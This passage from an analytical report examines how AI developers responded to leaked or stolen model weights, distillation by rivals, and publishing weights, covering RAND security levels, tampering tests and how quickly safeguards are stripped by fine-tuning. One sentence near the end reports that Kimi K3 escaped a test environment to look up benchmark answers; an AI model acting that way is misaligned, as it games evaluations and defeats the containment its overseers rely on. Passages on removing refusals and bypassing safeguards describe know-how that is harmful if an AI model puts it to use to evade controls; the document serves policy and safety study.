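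Finally, a developer can decide not to publish. With r = 0.2, even maximum effort on a published model leaves 80 of the 100 units of harm, while ordinary effort on a hosted model leaves 50. A developer that takes misuse seriously and has no durable safeguards would do better to keep the weights private, unless the benefits of publishing, which this calculation leaves out, outweigh the extra harm.

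## What did developers change after weights leaked?

Meta, NovelAI and Mistral each lost control of a model's weights between October 2022 and January 2024. None of the three is known to have changed its safety practices because of the leak. Meta did far more safety work on its next model, but it had other reasons for that, and it made that model's weights easier to get. Anthropic, whose weights are not known to have leaked, has responded most clearly to the danger of losing them. It has put a lot of work into guarding its weights, though probably not enough to stop a determined government.

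### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. It offered the weights only to researchers it approved case by case. On 3 March, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports that copies spread quickly and someone asked Meta to add the link to its page for the model's code.

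A Meta spokesperson told CyberScoop that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process", but that the release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness. Meta also asked the code-sharing site GitHub to remove a program that downloaded the weights, though this could not recover the copies people already had.

Meta had not guarded the weights closely before they leaked. The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMA leak shows secure AI deployment* reports that many Reddit users said Meta had granted access without asking much. The leak therefore showed that a company can't give a file to many outsiders and expect all of them to keep it private, but it revealed little about Meta's computer security.

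On 6 June 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the leak of LLaMA's weights. They accepted that open access can help outsiders find and fix faults, but they thought Meta should have expected the weights to spread and saw no sign that it had seriously assessed the risk. They wrote that ChatGPT refused to write a note from someone posing as a person's son to ask for money, while LLaMA complied. They also contrasted Meta's sparse account of its testing with the longer documents OpenAI had published about GPT-4.

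The senators asked Meta nine questions and wanted answers by 15 June. They asked how Meta had vetted the researchers, what it had done to keep the weights from spreading, and whether it had considered offering LLaMA as a hosted model. In their fourth question, the most relevant here, they asked whether Meta had changed its policies or plans because of the leak and what lessons it had learned. A dated answer would be the best evidence on this case, but Meta does not appear to have published one.

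### From LLaMA to Llama 2

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, six weeks after the letter. The paper that introduced it, *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), documents much more safety work than the paper that introduced the first family, *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023).

| Practice | LLaMA, February 2023 | Llama 2, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | For quality, language and duplicates | Also removed sites with a lot of personal information, but not toxic text |
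| Testing before release | Standard tests of toxicity, bias and truthfulness | Similar tests, plus attempts by more than 350 people to provoke harmful answers |
| Refusal training | None | Chat versions only |
| Tampering evaluation | None reported | None reported |
| Decision to release | Weights for approved researchers | Weights for almost anyone who accepted the licence, including businesses |

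The people who tried to provoke harmful answers included specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law. They also tested whether the models could help someone make weapons. Meta collected more than a million human comparisons of pairs of answers and used them to train the chat models to be helpful and safe. It delayed the release of the 34-billion-parameter version because it had not had time to test it enough. Delaying a release for testing is one of the signs of care set out earlier, and the LLaMA paper reports nothing comparable.

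Almost all of this work went into the chat versions. Meta also published the base models, the true successors to LLaMA, which had no refusal training. In a test of toxic text about minority groups, the largest Llama 2 base model produced toxic answers about 25% of the time, which was no better than LLaMA. The largest chat model did so 0.01% of the time. Touvron and colleagues suggested that the base models had not improved because Meta had chosen not to filter the training data aggressively, to keep the models useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech.

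Someone who wanted a model without safeguards could download a base model directly from Meta. If the leak had taught Meta to prepare for misuse of its weights, we would expect safeguards in the base models and an evaluation of tampering, but both are missing. Safety improved most in the product that ordinary people would talk to.

### Did the leak cause the change?

Meta would probably have trained Llama 2's chat versions to refuse harmful requests even if no one had leaked LLaMA. ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022 and become hugely popular, and any company that offered a rival chatbot had to stop it from insulting users or giving them dangerous advice. LLaMA was a research model that continued whatever text it was given, so its developers had less reason to teach it to refuse.

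The dates also limit how much the leak could have influenced Llama 2. According to the Llama 2 model card, Meta trained the model between January and July 2023, so the project began before the leak. Meta could still have added safety work in March or June. But in the Llama 2 paper, Meta explains its release strategy without giving the leak as a reason for any of its precautions.

Government pressure was also growing. On 21 July, three days after the release of Llama 2, the White House announced voluntary commitments by seven companies, including Meta. The companies promised to have people inside and outside the company test their models before release, and to report publicly on the models' limits. Meta had a reason to release a well-documented model while it was negotiating those commitments.

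OpenAI also increased its testing and reporting, although its weights had not leaked. In March 2023 it published a long account of GPT-4's risks, for which more than 50 outside experts had tested the model. It had published nothing on that scale with GPT-3 in 2020. The increase at Meta is therefore weak evidence that the leak had an effect. The comparison is rough, because the intervals differ and OpenAI had a paid product to protect, but it suggests that the changes at both companies had a shared cause.

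The senators may still have influenced how much Meta disclosed, even if the testing was already under way. They criticised Meta's thin documentation, and six weeks later Meta published thorough documentation. Internal emails or drafts from that spring could show whether the criticism had an effect.

The leak may have affected Meta's choice to publish the weights more than it affected the company's safeguards. After March 2023, limiting LLaMA to approved researchers no longer kept out anyone willing to download a pirated copy. Meta could have offered its next model only as a hosted service, as the senators suggested, but it removed most of the restrictions instead.

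Meta also had a commercial reason to favour openness. Programmers had begun to improve the leaked model and make it run on cheap computers. In an internal memo that became public in May 2023, a Google engineer called Meta the one clear winner from the leak because it had gained so much free labour. Meta had already favoured openness before the leak, and in 2022 it had published most sizes of an earlier language model called OPT. The leak therefore probably did not create Meta's preference for openness, though it may have strengthened it.

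The leak's effect differed between safety practices. Meta tested its next model more and told the public more about it, but no longer tried to limit who could hold the weights.

### NovelAI and Miqu

NovelAI, a small company, sold access to an anime-style image generator. In October 2022, days after the service opened, an intruder broke into the company's code repositories, and a file containing its software and model weights appeared on 4chan. NovelAI confirmed the break-in and the loss of source code, and said it was investigating.

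NovelAI had a clear reason to tighten its security, since customers could now run its product without paying. It had much less reason to add safeguards against misuse, because it had built the model on Stable Diffusion, an image model whose weights anyone could already download, and because it attracted customers partly by placing fewer restrictions on what they could make than its competitors did. Its public statements after the theft were about the break-in rather than possible misuse of the model.

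Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of weights. They may have left out the NovelAI case because the model was a modest adaptation of a free one, or because the company's announcement mentioned only software and source code.

In late January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a language model called "Miqu" to Hugging Face. Its answers closely resembled those of a model that the French developer Mistral offered only as a hosted service. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, soon confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an older model, which Mistral had made by further training Llama 2. The leaked copy was quantised, meaning that its weights were stored less precisely to make the file smaller.

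Mensch said that the copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a company trace where a file came from. Mistral had therefore already planned for a leak. On the model's download page, Mensch suggested that the uploader consider giving credit, but he didn't demand that the uploader remove the model.

Mistral's next releases show no clear change in approach. In February 2024 it launched its most capable model, Mistral Large, as a hosted model, and in April it published the weights of Mixtral 8x22B. Before the leak, it had also offered some models as hosted services and published the weights of others. It may have become, without announcing it, more selective about which customers received its private weights.

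None of the three leaks led to a disaster that the public could trace to the weights, and the developers suffered little. LLaMA's leak made Meta more popular with programmers, NovelAI stayed in business, and Mensch used the announcement about Miqu to advertise his company's progress. No AI developer has yet faced as much pressure over a leak as the worms put on Microsoft, so these cases can't show how one would respond to it.

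### Leaks and thefts since 2024

In July 2024, a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 appeared online a day before Meta published it, too late to affect how Meta prepared the model. No later leak or theft of a leading developer's private weights appears to have become public by early December 2026. This lack of public cases is weak evidence of good security, since a theft can stay secret.

Outsiders have reached other parts of the developers' systems. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent commentary on the company's own document, the key gave access to Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic fixed the flaw the day it learned of it and said nobody had reached the weights. In September, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic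 model* (2026) reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had broken into OpenAI. This shows that a small team can get past some of a leading developer's defences, though such a break-in does not necessarily bring an intruder near the weights.

### RAND's five levels

RAND's scale, the most widely used one for weight security, describes the attackers that each level should stop.

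| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hackers in a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
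| 5 | The most capable states pursuing a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The higher levels are much harder to reach because such attackers have more than money. A state can recruit an employee, tamper with equipment before it reaches a company, or use a flaw nobody else knows about. RAND counted 38 distinct ways to attack weights, and a developer that blocks all but one is still vulnerable to an attacker who can use the remaining one.

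Security levels depend on which attackers a developer can stop, so a developer's level can also fall while its defences stay the same. If AI tools allow ten criminals to do what once took a hundred government hackers, defences that used to reach level 3 may no longer do so, and the developer may have to improve them steadily to stay at that level.

### What developers have promised and done

In the White House commitments of July 2023, seven companies promised to invest in protecting "proprietary and unreleased" weights from outsiders and insiders. The promise came four months after the LLaMA leak, but there is little evidence that the companies were reacting to it. Only Meta had suffered a prominent leak, and it had just published the weights of its latest model.

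Several developers later tied their security measures to how dangerous a model could be. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 set its security targets using RAND's levels, recommending level 2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons and level 4 for models that could automate AI research.

The model most worth stealing may be one the developer has not published. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that companies should extend their security rules to models they use only internally, and protect these models against at least RAND's fourth class of attackers. It names OpenAI as an apparent exception among developers because, under OpenAI's policy, internal models may need extra security.

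In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter standard called ASL-3, which includes protecting the weights against attackers who do not work for a state. Anthropic did this because it could no longer rule out that the model needed this protection, though its tests had not shown that it did. In the same month, Anthropic made the standard easier to meet by no longer requiring protection against sophisticated insiders.

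The company's August 2026 risk report lists ten controls on its weights. For example, two people must approve access to the weights, and staff with powerful cloud accounts must prove their identity every hour. The public version leaves out caveats on six of the ten, as the independent commentary notes, so outsiders can't judge how well they work.

Another control limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, which works because the weights are so large. An intruder copying 2 terabytes of weights would need about 33 minutes at 1 gigabyte per second, but more than four and a half days at 5 megabytes per second, which gives the company far longer to detect the copying through its monitoring.

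Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a larger effort that began in early April. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams temporarily stopped building most new features. It cut the number of people and programs with permanent access to systems containing weights or customer data, and it set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

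This is the best evidence that the threat of theft can change what a developer does. The episode resembles Microsoft's pause in 2002, except that Microsoft acted after its customers had suffered. Anthropic says it acted partly because Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. But it also had other reasons, including the growing number of AI agents working inside the company and its rapidly expanding infrastructure. It published its description of the episode a month after disclosing that its models had broken into other organisations' systems, when it had a strong incentive to appear careful. It does not say how many accounts lost access to the weights.

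Competition works against such efforts. Transformer's *America’s sloppiness could boost China’s AI race* reports that Anthropic weakened its safety commitments earlier in 2026 and openly cited pressure to keep up with rivals. The company could therefore spend months on security while committing to less on safety than before.

### The December 2026 reviews

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on RAND's scale. A company at level 3 can keep out criminals but cannot reliably stop government hackers. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, attributes the ratings to two people familiar with the matter.

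Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that neither had fully reached level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. Reuters could not verify the report.

Anthropic's objection casts more doubt on the precise rating than on the general finding. Its August report says that the company does not protect against sophisticated insiders or against states that use chains of previously unknown flaws, and that no other leading developer does either. RAND's third level includes insiders as well as criminal gangs, so a company that does not protect against sophisticated insiders could easily fall just short of it.

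The ratings do not show whether security has improved, because there is no public rating of the same companies from 2023 that used the same method. Both companies could have strengthened their defences a great deal and still be at level 3, since the next level requires them to stop a far more capable attacker.

The gap remains partly because closing it could slow the development of new models. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports Rosen's view that the companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more strictly and let fewer employees access sensitive information.

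An invented example shows why a company might decline to strengthen its security. Suppose a theft of weights would cost the developer $2 billion and everyone else $8 billion, and stronger security would lower the chance of a theft this year from 10% to 5%. The expected savings would be $100 million for the developer and $400 million for everyone else. If the added security slowed research at a cost of $200 million to the developer, the company would be better off without it, even though the total benefit is two and a half times the cost. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the government should require the companies to do much more. The example supports her view if the harm to others is that large.

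Secrecy would reduce the pressure further, since customers can't punish a company for a theft they never hear about. Outside reviews like those in December can partly replace that pressure by exposing weaknesses before anyone is known to have exploited them.

### Responses to distillation

Developers have a more direct financial reason to prevent distillation, in which rivals train models on the outputs of the developers' models. *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms Accused of Stealing Claude* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that on 8 September 2026, US agencies accused six China-based companies of extracting the abilities of American models on an industrial scale. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) names the agencies as the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

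The companies had known about the problem long before the September warning. Just Security traces it to 2024, when Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly connected with DeepSeek draw large amounts of data from OpenAI's service. The best-documented defences also came before the warning, so it can't have caused them.

Anthropic's figures show why closing suspicious accounts isn't enough. It attributed roughly 16 million exchanges to three Chinese laboratories. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10000 vulnerabilities* attributes more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. The 24,000 accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each. Anthropic considers about 10,000 transcripts enough for a successful attack if they make the copying model clearly better at risky tasks. If each exchange counts as one transcript, 15 accounts with average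 use would supply that many.

Anthropic therefore also tries to make the answers less useful for training. Since Claude Opus 4, it has shown customers a summary of the model's reasoning by default. In a newer method, a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, writes shorter paraphrases of the short passages that a larger model produces between actions, such as an explanation of what it will do next after searching a file. This is meant to show rivals less of how the larger model works through a task.

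Anthropic tested the two methods by training other models on real transcripts and measuring how much those models improved. The methods clearly reduced the improvement in programming and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic describes the methods as "not yet highly robust" against someone trying to get around them. At the end of the period its August report covers, they applied only to Claude Fable 5. A fault had weakened the newer method for a few days after that model's launch.

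Transformer describes a study suggesting that Chinese companies used American models' reasoning to improve Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, but the study's researchers call the results inconclusive.

Anthropic's response to distillation is easier to document than any developer's response to a leak, partly because the copying happens through the company's own service, where the company can still act.

Some of the defences have drawbacks for safety. Outside researchers who use a hosted model also see only the summary of its reasoning, which makes it harder for them to notice faults. Anthropic also notes in its August report that stealing the weights becomes more attractive as the company closes other ways of getting its models' abilities without its safeguards.

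## Do developers who publish weights on purpose take more care?

Most organisations that published popular models in 2025 reported little work on the dangers specific to open weights. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss and Stability AI's changes to its image generator, Stable Diffusion, are the clearest cases of publication making a developer more careful. In 2026 two Chinese developers began to cite safety when releasing models. Both had published weights before, so publication alone can't explain the change.

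### What developers reported in 2025

Casper and colleagues surveyed what the developers of popular open-weight models say about safety. They ranked organisations by total downloads on Hugging Face as of 15 October 2025 and took the top ten that had released a general-purpose language model that year. They chose each organisation's most downloaded model and counted models that shared a report as one family.

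The sample therefore represents ten organisations rather than the ten most popular models. It includes a university group but not Meta, Mistral or Moonshot. The survey also covered six image and video generators, most of which earlier studies had linked to deepfakes.

Casper and colleagues checked each model's technical report or model card for five practices that could still matter once other people have the weights.

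| Practice | What it involves | Language families that report it (of 10) | Image and video models that report it (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data curation for safety | Keeping harmful material out of training | 6 | 2 |
| Tamper-resistant training | Training the model so that its safeguards are harder to remove | 0 | 0 |
| Tampering evaluation | Altering the model as an attacker would, then testing it | 1 | 0 |
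| Staged deployment | Widening access step by step before publication | 0 | 0 |
| Provenance methods | Marking or comparing weights to trace where a model came from | 0 | 0 |

The six reports of data curation range from a few sentences for Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 to a whole section for IBM's Granite 3.3. Six is a generous count, because some of these passages describe safety training at a later stage, not the removal of harmful material from the first and largest stage of training. Removing that material is more likely to make a model resist tampering than later safety training is.

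The survey measured only how much a developer wrote: nothing, one to three sentences, a paragraph, or a dedicated section or paper. The length of a description does not show how good the filter is. Casper and colleagues say that their table is not a scorecard.

They also think that private companies currently have limited incentives to develop robust safeguards for open-weight models, and that some major developers hinder outside safety testing through legal terms or technical obstacles. If publishing weights put strong pressure on developers to build protection into the model, more of the ten should have had something to report.

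### Why no mention does not mean no use

A developer that doesn't mention a practice may not have used it, may have used it without writing about it, or may have had no method that worked well enough to use. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

The survey found no mention of staged deployment for Stable Diffusion's first version, but it relied on a research paper from 2021. Stability AI gave the weights to researchers on 10 August 2022 and to the public 12 days later, so the paper came out too early to describe either step. The survey's staged deployment category may also miss ordinary trial periods, since Casper and colleagues concentrate on technical methods such as keeping part of a model on the developer's server.

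Developers can also add safety information after a release when someone asks for it. DeepSeek published little about safety when it released its R1 model in January 2025. That September, the journal *Nature* published a revised version of the R1 paper with much more about safety testing, which the journal's reviewers had requested.

The survey's result for tampering evaluations probably misses less unreported work than its other results, because a company that altered its own model and found nothing alarming would have good reason to publish that, as OpenAI did. The other nine developers probably either ran no such test or preferred not to discuss what they found. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk about the survey, Casper says that few developers have adopted these evaluations and that researchers are still unsure which ones are best.

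A standard reporting form would make it easier to interpret what developers leave out. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a checklist on which developers would report whether they retested the model's safety after later training and how much effort it takes to get around the safeguards. But numerical results are optional, so a developer could complete the checklist and still give outsiders little to check.

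### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI's tests before it released gpt-oss in August 2025 are the best evidence for the pressure argument, because they addressed a danger created by publishing the weights.

Besides training the model to stop refusing requests, the company's researchers trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it search the web. For hacking, they trained it on exercises that require breaking into a test system to find hidden text. They then compared the altered model with other open-weight models and with o3, one of OpenAI's most capable hosted models at the time.

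The altered model generally did worse than o3, which was below the level that OpenAI's safety policy classes as "High" risk in either field. It was slightly better than other open-weight models at some biology tasks but did not greatly extend what was already available.

That was more reassuring about marginal risk than about total risk. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading hosted model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's open-weight models did about as well, and the best models came within five points of the estimated score of human experts. A developer may add little to the existing danger either because its model is weak or because other developers have already published strong ones.

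OpenAI also asked METR and SecureBio, two organisations that assess AI risks, and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method. They made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. For example, it added a test of whether the model could find mistakes in laboratory procedures. The reviewers read a draft and questioned the researchers. Their advice improved the tests, but they did not repeat the experiments and so did not independently confirm the results.

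The prospect of release clearly influenced what OpenAI tested. But its main business had already given it a safety policy, specialist staff and a more capable hosted model for comparison. A smaller developer could face the same pressure but be unable to do the same work. Thinking Machines also tested altered versions of its Inkling models, in 2026.

### Stable Diffusion and its training data

Stability AI itself named publication as a reason for a safeguard in Stable Diffusion. It published the first version in August 2022, and people soon used the model to make pornography, including fake images of real people. In September, US congresswoman Anna Eshoo urged the government to act against the release of such models.

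Stability AI then hesitated to release version 1.5. Daniel Jeffries, one of its executives, explained in October that regulators and the public wanted the company to do more to prevent illegal and harmful uses. Runway, which had helped develop the model, published version 1.5 anyway.

Stability AI changed its data filtering for Stable Diffusion 2, released in November 2022, removing most sexual content from the training images. Emad Mostaque, its chief executive, told users that an open model couldn't contain both children and sexual content, because people would combine them. This reason applies especially to a model that anyone can run without supervision.

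Many users disliked the result. The filter had also removed many ordinary pictures of people, which made the new model worse at drawing them. In December Stability AI released version 2.1 with a looser filter. Users who wanted the old abilities could keep using version 1.5.

The problems with the training data took longer to emerge. Stable Diffusion was trained on captioned images from collections of links compiled by LAION, a German non-profit. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding more than 3,200 entries of suspected child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, the largest collection, and said outside organisations had confirmed about 1,000 of them. LAION withdrew the collection and in August 2024 published a new version, after removing 2,236 links with the help of child protection organisations.

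Outside scrutiny led to a correction here, much as the optimists predict. But the researchers could search the collection because LAION had published it. Stable Diffusion's weights alone would not have given them a list of images to check, and most developers of open-weight models do not publish their training data.

The correction did not change models already trained on the old collection. Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face at about the time LAION published the corrected collection, but other people already had copies. Runway described the removal as the routine retirement of old research models.

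### Filters published alongside models

Some developers publish a filter as a separate model. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, released in September 2025, classifies text in 119 languages as safe, controversial or unsafe. The controversial category lets a company decide how strict to be. One version checks an answer while the main model is still writing it, so an application can stop a harmful answer partway through.

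Casper and colleagues left such filters out of their main count because hosted models use them too and anyone with the weights can switch them off. They still regard Qwen3Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian and NVIDIA's NemoGuard as meaningful contributions. Google and OpenAI have also published filter models, so at least five of the ten surveyed organisations have released one.

The survey therefore understates how careful these five developers are, at least towards businesses that build on their models. A free filter helps a company stop its support chatbot from insulting customers. It also makes the main model more attractive to businesses, so a developer may publish a filter to win users even if it isn't worried about misuse.

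### Releases in 2026

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) announced on 16 July that the model was available through the company's own services and that the weights would follow by 27 July. Moonshot gave a technical reason for the interval, which might otherwise look like a staged release. It said it was working with the companies and programmers who would run the model elsewhere.

British and American government testers used the interval to examine Kimi K3's hacking abilities. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared the model with GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model for hacking as of June, and with the leading American hosted models.

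| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US hosted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Flaws, out of 41, exploited to run the attacker's own code | Not given | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, a clear advance on GLM-5.2. The network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attacker, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-run company.

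The testers also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks. Its weights were not yet public, so Moonshot could still have added filters to its service. Publication therefore can't fully explain the weak protection. The testers published their findings on 23 July. Moonshot later released the weights, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). The company could point out that its model was far behind the best hosted ones.

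Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 followed in August. In *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI says that, as far as they know, this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying a release of weights. Concordia AI has worked with Z.AI on safety, so it has some interest in Z.AI's reputation. The release still contrasts with the survey, because the report on Z.AI's earlier GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the five practices.

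The delay gave defenders a head start, but it did less to protect the published model. Z.AI said it had screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these measures, only the training stays with the weights once they are published. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulated tests by Anthropic, a competitor, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. A hosted model can have protections that no published model can keep, so the comparison is better evidence of the danger to others than of how hard each company tried.

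In October, Moonshot changed the training for its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material on cyberattacks before the open release because it did not want to extend what freely available models could do. Moonshot tested the effect with tasks that involve exploiting real software flaws.

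| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

Without the cuts, the new model would have scored 57.2 points higher than Kimi K3. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Moonshot made a real sacrifice by accepting a worse score on its own test, but the model it chose to publish was still far better at hacking than the previous one.

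Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more training. The company presumably left the hacking material out of the additional training only, since it could no longer change what Kimi K3 had already learned. Someone with the weights could try to train the model on the omitted material.

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, thinks it is unusual for a company to describe reduced abilities so frankly at a product launch. He notes that nobody outside the company could check the figures until it published the weights, which it promised to do by 4 November.

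Z.AI and Moonshot had published weights before, so something else must have changed by the autumn of 2026. One change was that their models had become much better at hacking. Constantin also reports that the White House accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips, and that Kimi K3 attracted scrutiny in August after it escaped from a test environment to look up the answers to a benchmark. Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reports that policy analysts in China were warning that stricter regulation of open-weight models might come soon.

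Moonshot's stated reason still depends on publication, because it concerned what freely available models can do. The most likely explanation is that publication began to matter more to these companies once their models became dangerous enough for governments to notice.

### Meta after Llama

Meta published less about the safety of its Llama 4 models than its own policy might suggest. It released the models' weights in April 2025, two months after adopting a framework for judging whether a model could cause catastrophic harm. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that Meta published no assessment of the models against this framework, and that the framework did not commit it to publishing one. Meta may have carried out the assessment privately, but people outside the company could not tell whether it had.

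Meta then became less willing to publish weights. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that very capable AI would raise new safety concerns and that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He told investors the same day that some models were becoming too large for most people to use and that sharing them might mainly help competitors. He also said that Meta expected to keep publishing leading models.

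In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first of its Muse models, as a hosted model, without publishing its weights. It said it hoped to publish the weights of later versions. In the announcement, Meta described testing the model for risks involving biological and chemical weapons, hacking and loss of human control, before and after adding safeguards. It said more about the dangers of Muse Spark than about those of Llama 4, whose weights anyone could download.

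Safety may have contributed to Meta's decision to keep Muse Spark's weights private, but the commercial reasons would have been enough. Llama 4 had disappointed many programmers, and Meta had since spent heavily on a new research group. A company that stops giving its models away can charge for them and keep its methods from competitors. If safety had been the main concern, Meta could have helped outsiders judge its decision by naming the test result or missing safeguard that prevented publication.

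Withholding weights can also be the most careful choice. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic gave defenders limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, which they used to find more than 10,000 flaws before attackers had anything similar. This protected people without making the model itself harder to misuse. Zhang notes that government bodies in Britain and the United States regard restricting the release of weights as one of the strongest safeguards, but have no clear procedure for deciding when to use it.

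### Comparing open and hosted developers

Published assessments usually rate the leading developers of hosted models above those that publish weights. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, graded the safety practices of eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, Z.AI and DeepSeek, all known for open-weight models, received a D, and Alibaba a D−. But xAI, which mostly hosts its models, also received a D.

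Özcan and colleagues also found large differences between companies. They criticised Mistral for publishing only a framework for moderating what users type, without further tests of dangerous abilities. A year and a half later, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that open-weight models did worst in a new comparison of how leading models behave when acting on their own.

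That comparison measures the behaviour of models, which is only an indirect sign of how much care their developers took. A large company can produce a safer model than a small one because it has more staff and money. Documentation is also an imperfect sign, since companies differ in how much they disclose. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) therefore recommends reporting separately on access to a model, its behaviour and its documentation. It does not conclude from its audit that developers of open-weight models generally invest less in safety.

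Even perfect measurements would leave a selection problem, because the most careful developers may choose not to publish their weights. Suppose six developers would score 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3 for care if they all hosted their models, and that publishing weights raises any developer's score by one point. The three most careful developers keep their weights private and average 7. The other three publish, so their scores rise to 6, 5 and 4, an average of 5. The developers that publish still score two points lower on average, even though publishing made each of them more careful.

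A company also selects which of its own models to publish. It may publish only its weaker models, and reasonably test them less, or it may publish only the models that passed its tests.

Comparing models from the same company controls for differences between companies, but the two best-documented cases conflict. OpenAI ran tests on gpt-oss because it was going to publish the weights, while Meta reported more about Muse Spark, which it hosted, than about Llama 4. But Muse Spark came out a year later and was more capable, so Meta would probably have tested it more thoroughly anyway.

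## Do unsafe capabilities spread faster than safeguards after a release?

A developer may take more care with a model because it plans to publish the weights, but the release may still leave the public less safe. Everyone who downloads the weights gets the model's abilities permanently and can decide whether to keep its safeguards. A better safeguard protects people only where someone installs it. But once one skilled person has removed a model's refusals, thousands of people who couldn't have done so themselves can download the modified model.

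The evidence mostly supports this argument for refusal training and similar safeguards, which people remove easily and often. The effects of filtering the training data last much longer, at least in biology. How much extra harm a release causes is less clear, because it depends on what attackers could already do and how quickly defenders can respond.

### How long safeguards last

Researchers test a safeguard's durability by training the model on harmful material and counting the steps before the safeguard fails. A step is one small update to the weights, based on a batch of examples.

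According to Casper and colleagues, developers of such safeguards often report that they withstand hostile training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but when other researchers attack them, even the most durable last only several hundred training steps. Comparing these figures directly exaggerates the gap, because one counts examples and the other counts steps, which can each use many examples. At 16 examples a step, 300 steps would use 4,800 examples, so some claims in the thousands may be roughly right, though claims of tens of thousands would still be several times too high.

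The gap exists partly because designers of safeguards prepare a model for a narrow range of attacks. A safeguard that stops one kind of attack can fail against another, and an attacker needs only one that works. The safeguards that held out longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

Training a finished model to refuse requests or "unlearn" a subject seems to hide the model's knowledge more than erase it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues that a model's knowledge isn't arranged so that anyone can remove one subject after training.

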